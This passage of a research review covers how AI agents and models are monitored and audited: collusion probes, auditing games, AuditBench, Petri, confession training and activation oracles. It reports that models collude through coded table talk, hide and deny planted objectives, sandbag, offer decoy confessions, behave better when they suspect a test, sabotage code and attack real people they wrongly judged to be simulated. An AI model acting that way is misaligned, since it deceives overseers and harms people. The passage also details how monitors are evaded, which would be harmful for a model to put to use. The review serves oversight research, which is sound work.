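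2. Train a probe to tell the colluding agents' activations from the honest ones.
3. Apply the probe to each agent in a new group, which gives each agent a suspicion score.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict on the group.

The fourth step is difficult because the overseer doesn't know how many agents are colluding. Suppose there are five agents, and honest agents' scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If one agent scores 4 and the others score 0, the highest score is strong evidence of collusion, since only about one in 6,000 honest groups would have a score that high. The average score of 0.8 is weaker evidence, since about 4% of honest groups would have an average at least that high.

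Now suppose four agents score 1.5 and one scores 0. The highest score is unremarkable, because 29% of honest groups reach it. But the average is 1.2, which only about 0.4% of honest groups reach. The rule that is best at finding one obvious colluder is therefore worse at finding several subtle ones. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case, and none of the rules they tried did best on every task.

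The researchers tested the probes on a game of blackjack in which one agent counts cards and secretly tells a teammate when to bet more. The two invent a code before each game and hide it in ordinary table talk. Although the probes had been trained only on committee examples, the best method for each of four openly available models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which saw only the conversation, marked every game as collusion when asked to look for suspicious behaviour, so its answers could not be used to tell colluding games from honest ones.

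The researchers also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had instructed, with only partial success. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have had almost nothing to find.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

Such probes may mostly detect the instruction to collude, since every colluder in Rose and colleagues' main tests received that instruction and no honest agent did. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested this by adding agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

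A probe trained by the published method couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The researchers then trained a probe that treated refusers as honest. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. The probe had relied mostly on the instruction and on a note in the refusers' prompts saying that they had declined.

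To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers instructed agents to collude but told them they could refuse. About three quarters colluded (1,802 agents, while 560 refused). Because all of them had the same prompt, the instruction couldn't help a probe trained on their choices separate the two groups. The probe still distinguished colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73.

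This probe is a weak alarm, however. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 4% of the alarms would be correct, so an overseer could use them to choose discussions for closer inspection but not to punish anyone.

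AI judges that read the conversation did less well than the probe. The better of the two caught 25% of attempts at the same rate of false alarms. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued in public for the group's secret choice before the vote, so the judge had little to notice. If the probe and the judge miss cases independently, using both would catch 59% of attempts, with false alarms in about 2% of honest discussions. Nobody has shown that their misses are independent, but they rely on different evidence.

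Results were more encouraging for agents that researchers had trained to pursue a collusive goal, with no instruction in the prompt. Probes identified these agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the probes' training data included no such agents. These agents more closely resemble the dangerous case of a model that acquires a hidden aim in training, but the probes may have detected some other trace of the artificial training. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which outside auditors often lack.

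### Choosing a monitor

The evidence most clearly supports showing the monitor each action in a new conversation. This avoids self-attribution bias with only a modest drawback, and it works even if the monitor is a copy of the system it checks. Developers should also test the monitor on work that its own model produced, since tests on other work can miss the bias.

The best second check is a monitor built on a different model, preferably from another developer. It doesn't have to be as capable as the first monitor if it makes different mistakes. If developers can access activations, a probe can serve the same purpose, as long as its training data includes agents that were told to collude and refused.

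The case for hiding information from monitors is weaker because it rests on invented scenarios. Still, a monitor rarely needs to be told the name of the model it is watching, how well the two have worked together, or whether a bad report will lead to a shutdown. It does need the full record of what the agent did, because some deception shows up only over many steps. Developers should store that record where the watched agents can't alter it and have someone ready to act on reports within minutes.

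Overseers can estimate how often a monitor fails to report misconduct by planting cases and counting how many it reports. If it reports 90 of 100 planted cases, it probably fails to report around a tenth of similar real ones. But a monitor that recognises planted cases as tests could report those and leave real misconduct unreported.

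## Can an AI auditor find what its target conceals?

A model that recognises an audit can seem safer than it is. Developers usually audit a model before releasing it, when they have little real misconduct to examine. The auditor therefore has to bring out any hidden behaviour itself, and the target may deny it or behave well until the audit ends.

### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to measure how good an auditor is. One team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and trains the model to deny it. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it.

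Marks and co-authors ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target model had learned to exploit invented flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game found the hidden objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic built AI agents that could start each game afresh. One of them, an investigator, could chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal states. In the game that the human teams had played, a single investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which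 raised the success rate to 42%.

If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but pooling their findings would work only if someone could tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game, and outside auditors often have neither. Anthropic also used the same game to develop and test the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

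A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This is easier because the researchers have already supplied the hypothesis.

Models can also hide their capabilities. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read answers could not identify the sandbagging models.

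### AuditBench's 56 targets

Results from a single target may not hold for others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 targets by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the target not to confess. One behaviour was to flatter every user. Others were harder to notice, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

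All the main targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

At first, the target models often confessed when asked. The researchers used an automated system to provoke confessions and had another model rewrite the replies so that they gave nothing away. The milder training taught the targets to imitate the rewritten replies, while the stricter training also taught them to avoid the original confessions. Confessions became much rarer, especially after the stricter training, but the targets kept their planted behaviours.

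The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of every target with each set of tools.

Three of the tools get around the target's tendency to answer as a careful assistant. In text completion, the target continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target has to continue from there.

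| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

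The three tools helped only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. Without that help, the auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have produced anyway.

User sampling, a tool that makes the target write users' messages, helped the auditor discover that a target favoured Anthropic researchers, which it rarely discovered through chat. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 audits of the targets with the milder confession training.

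Other tools made the auditor worse. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. When it had Petri's transcripts, the auditor questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable auditors may make better use of what tools reveal.

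How the targets were trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets trained on documents and given the milder confession training. On targets trained on demonstrations and given the stricter confession training, they succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can continue writing such documents. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of these targets, but in only about 31% of audits of the demonstration-trained targets.

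These rates overstate how much a developer would learn from a real audit. A developer with ten guesses and no answer key would have to check each guess. Every target in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model.

### Deception on both sides

Some behaviours appear only in particular situations, so the auditor has to invent those situations. Anthropic released a tool for this purpose, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model writes the target's instructions, sends messages as the user and makes up the results when the target tries to search a file or run a program. A judge model then scores the transcripts for misconduct.

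The auditor tries to convince the target that invented people and files are real. This is itself deception, and a target that suspects a test can deceive in return. Such an audit can therefore fail because the auditor deceives unconvincingly, even if it asks all the right questions.

Targets' suspicion that they are being tested has been a problem from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, particularly when the scenario was strange. In one transcript, it told the auditor, "I think you're testing me". *Petri 2.0*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make audits harder to recognise.

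A model that says it might be in a test may not be sure that it is, and may not act on the suspicion. If it said this just as often in real work, its behaviour in an audit could still be typical. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, and reading its reasoning may become a less reliable way to find out. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

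### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models conceal something, and that an auditor flags 60% of those and 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 conceal something, and the auditor flags 60 of them and passes 40. It also passes 855 of the 900 clean models. The chance that a model that passes is concealing something is

40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

The clean audit has cut the risk by more than half. Now suppose that the concealing models usually recognise the test, so the auditor flags only 10% of them. It passes the other 90, and the chance becomes

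90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%.

The audit now gives the developer almost no information, but a clean report looks the same in both cases. The developer is also unlikely to notice the difference from the pass rate, which rises only from 89.5% to 94.5%.

| Concealing models that the auditor flags | Chance of concealment after one clean audit | After two clean audits | Flagged models that really conceal something |
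|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 57% |
| 22% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 18% |

The middle row uses roughly the success rate on AuditBench's hardest targets. The figures for two audits assume that the audits fail independently, which is unlikely if the target recognises both as audits for the same reason.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the targets in their benchmark of planted behaviours not to confess, but did not train them to behave well when they suspected a test. An auditor that finds 60% of the planted behaviours in these targets could find far fewer in a model that behaves well when it suspects a test, so a developer who relies on the benchmark's detection rate could overestimate the auditor.

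### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The calculation depends on how much a target changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports an experiment on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the post's results very tentative, and this experiment covers a single task.

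A drop of that size would weaken an audit without making it useless. An auditor that ran ten independent scenarios would see at least one case of cheating 98% of the time if the target cheated at a rate of 34%, and 52% of the time if the rate were 7%. Running more scenarios can therefore help when suspicion only makes the target cheat less often, but not if the target stops misbehaving altogether whenever it suspects a test.

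In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked the model's internal states for suspicion that it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Developers could find out by running the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test, as peralice did.

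Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

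Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. A model that is careless whenever it believes a situation is simulated will sometimes mistake a real one for a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model suspects is weaker evidence, since the suspicion may be the only reason it behaved well.

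### Does realism help?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether a more realistic setting would make Petri harder to recognise. The original auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools and unconvincing results. They gave it the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which they had worked out by inspecting Claude Code's traffic. They then compared the audit transcripts with records of their own institute's real use of Claude Code.

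On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly tell an audit from real use. Even the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the audit only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still recognise the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself looked like a test even after realistic tools had removed other clues.

Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may do less damage, because if a real opportunity for sabotage would make the model just as suspicious, it should behave as it did in the audit. This argument would no longer hold if such work became so routine that the model stopped suspecting it, or if the model found a way to check that a situation was real.

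Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. A judge model flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. The models could recognise the scenarios as tests, which weakens the result. The researchers also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Petri can also deal with suspicion by going back to an earlier point in the conversation and trying again. This may select for attempts in which the target is suspicious but doesn't say so. Suppose a target is suspicious in 80% of attempts and says so in half of those. If the auditor discards every attempt in which the target voices suspicion, 60% of the attempts remain, and the target is suspicious without saying so in two thirds of them. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor for now, because auditors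 don't yet try very hard to find attempts without suspicion.

More realism doesn't necessarily change what an audit finds. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code. The audits became much harder to distinguish from real use, and their "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often the targets cheated didn't change significantly. Perhaps these targets didn't behave differently when they suspected an audit, or perhaps the improved audits were still too easy to recognise.

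### Teaching a target to confess

An auditor that can't fool its target might get a more honest answer by retraining it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each exchange, the model answered a school-level question, and half of these answers were wrong. The model then truthfully said whether its answer was correct.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions. In one, it had to plan a business trip while booking only American Airlines flights, which cost far more. The instructions told it to keep this objective strictly confidential.

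The original model always denied having a hidden objective when asked. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The retraining made the model more likely to confess afterwards, but didn't stop it from pursuing the hidden objective.

A target might hide its real objective by confessing to a different one. This could be worse for an auditor than a denial, because an auditor that has obtained a confession may stop looking. To test this tactic, the researchers gave the model a decoy objective to offer as a harmless explanation if it let slip that it had a second aim. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model revealed just as much about the real objective as it had without a decoy.

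Decoys worked much better against prefilling, in which the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4 begin its reply with words such as "My secret objective is". The model revealed every detail of its objective when it had no decoy, but when it had one, it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations and revealed 40% to 48% less about the real objective in three of the four tasks.

Some of the confessions may have come from disobedience more than honesty. The retraining also reduced how often GPT-4.1 followed its developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61% of the time, and the order to keep the secret was a developer instruction. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

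The test also made confession easier than it might be in practice, because the model's objective was written in its instructions. A model that acquires an objective during training may not be able to describe it, even if it answers honestly.

### A second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested a method for finding an aim that the target had learned in training. They trained an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights, which stayed off while the model answered. The researchers then switched them on and asked the persona to review the answer. The persona can draw on the model's internal states, but training the persona can't change how the model normally behaves.

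They used a public copy of the target from the 2025 game that Marks and co-authors ran. Half of the answers for review exploited one of the reward model's invented flaws.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The target, without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

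The persona caught about twice as many exploiting answers as the outside reader, which could rely only on the text. The persona's written reviews also often named the flaw. In one, it explained that it had added a country's population in brackets because its reward model favoured that.

These results are the best evidence so far that a method with access to a model's internal states can find what conversation misses. But the persona also mentioned a fictional Oxford study, so the target had probably learned about the flaws from text. AuditBench's targets confessed more readily when they had learned from documents, and a habit learned only through rewards might be harder for a model to report.

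The persona would also raise many false alarms if few answers exploited a flaw. If one in 100 did, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. It was poor at noticing invented statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false, so the persona would have nothing to reveal.

The honest persona can be deceived too, because it reads the same conversation as the main model. The researchers had Petri try to make the persona approve harmful answers. Petri succeeded on one model, Gemma, after about four attempts on average, mostly through role-play about hypnosis. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the persona's opening words protected another model, Qwen, for at least 50 attempts, but didn't help Gemma.

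### Reading a target's internal states

An auditor can also examine a target's internal states without asking the target to report on itself. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers fed its activations to an oracle and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states.

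Oracles did at least as well as the best prompting methods on two of the three kinds of secret the researchers tested. But an oracle that is right 21% of the time doesn't indicate which answers it is unsure of, so an auditor would need to check each answer in some other way.

AuditBench shows how much an auditor's success depends on the target. One target criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the auditor discovered this through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which interprets the target's internal states. With a helper model that wrote prompts for text completion or prefilling, it succeeded in 15 without access to those states.

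Five tools that used the target's internal states raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained targets with the milder confession training. On targets with the stricter training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Evidence from inside a model can suggest where to look, but it doesn't yet answer the questions that conversation leaves open. In one case, the target's secret was that it wrote programs to pass specific tests and presented them as complete solutions. A tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the secret.

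### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Most of these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, and natural ones may be harder to find. Training a model on a single behaviour changes a small part of its internal states in ways that tools can often read, while an aim that develops over long and varied training may leave fainter traces. Natural behaviours may also lack the simple description that makes a planted one easier for an auditor to guess.

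Behaviours that arise naturally might be easier to find in one respect, since developers don't normally train models to deny them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and was much more likely to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. Anthropic's auditing agents found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift towards spiritual themes.

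But these are only the behaviours that auditors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research, which shows that a natural behaviour can be hard to see even when the model hasn't been trained to conceal it.

Planted behaviours are therefore more useful for exposing a weak auditor than for certifying a good one. An auditor that can't find a planted preference for Russia's interests would probably miss a similar one that arose by accident. Finding the planted preference shows only that the auditor can find behaviours planted in that way, and AuditBench's results varied greatly with the method of planting. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on targets trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these targets future models will resemble.
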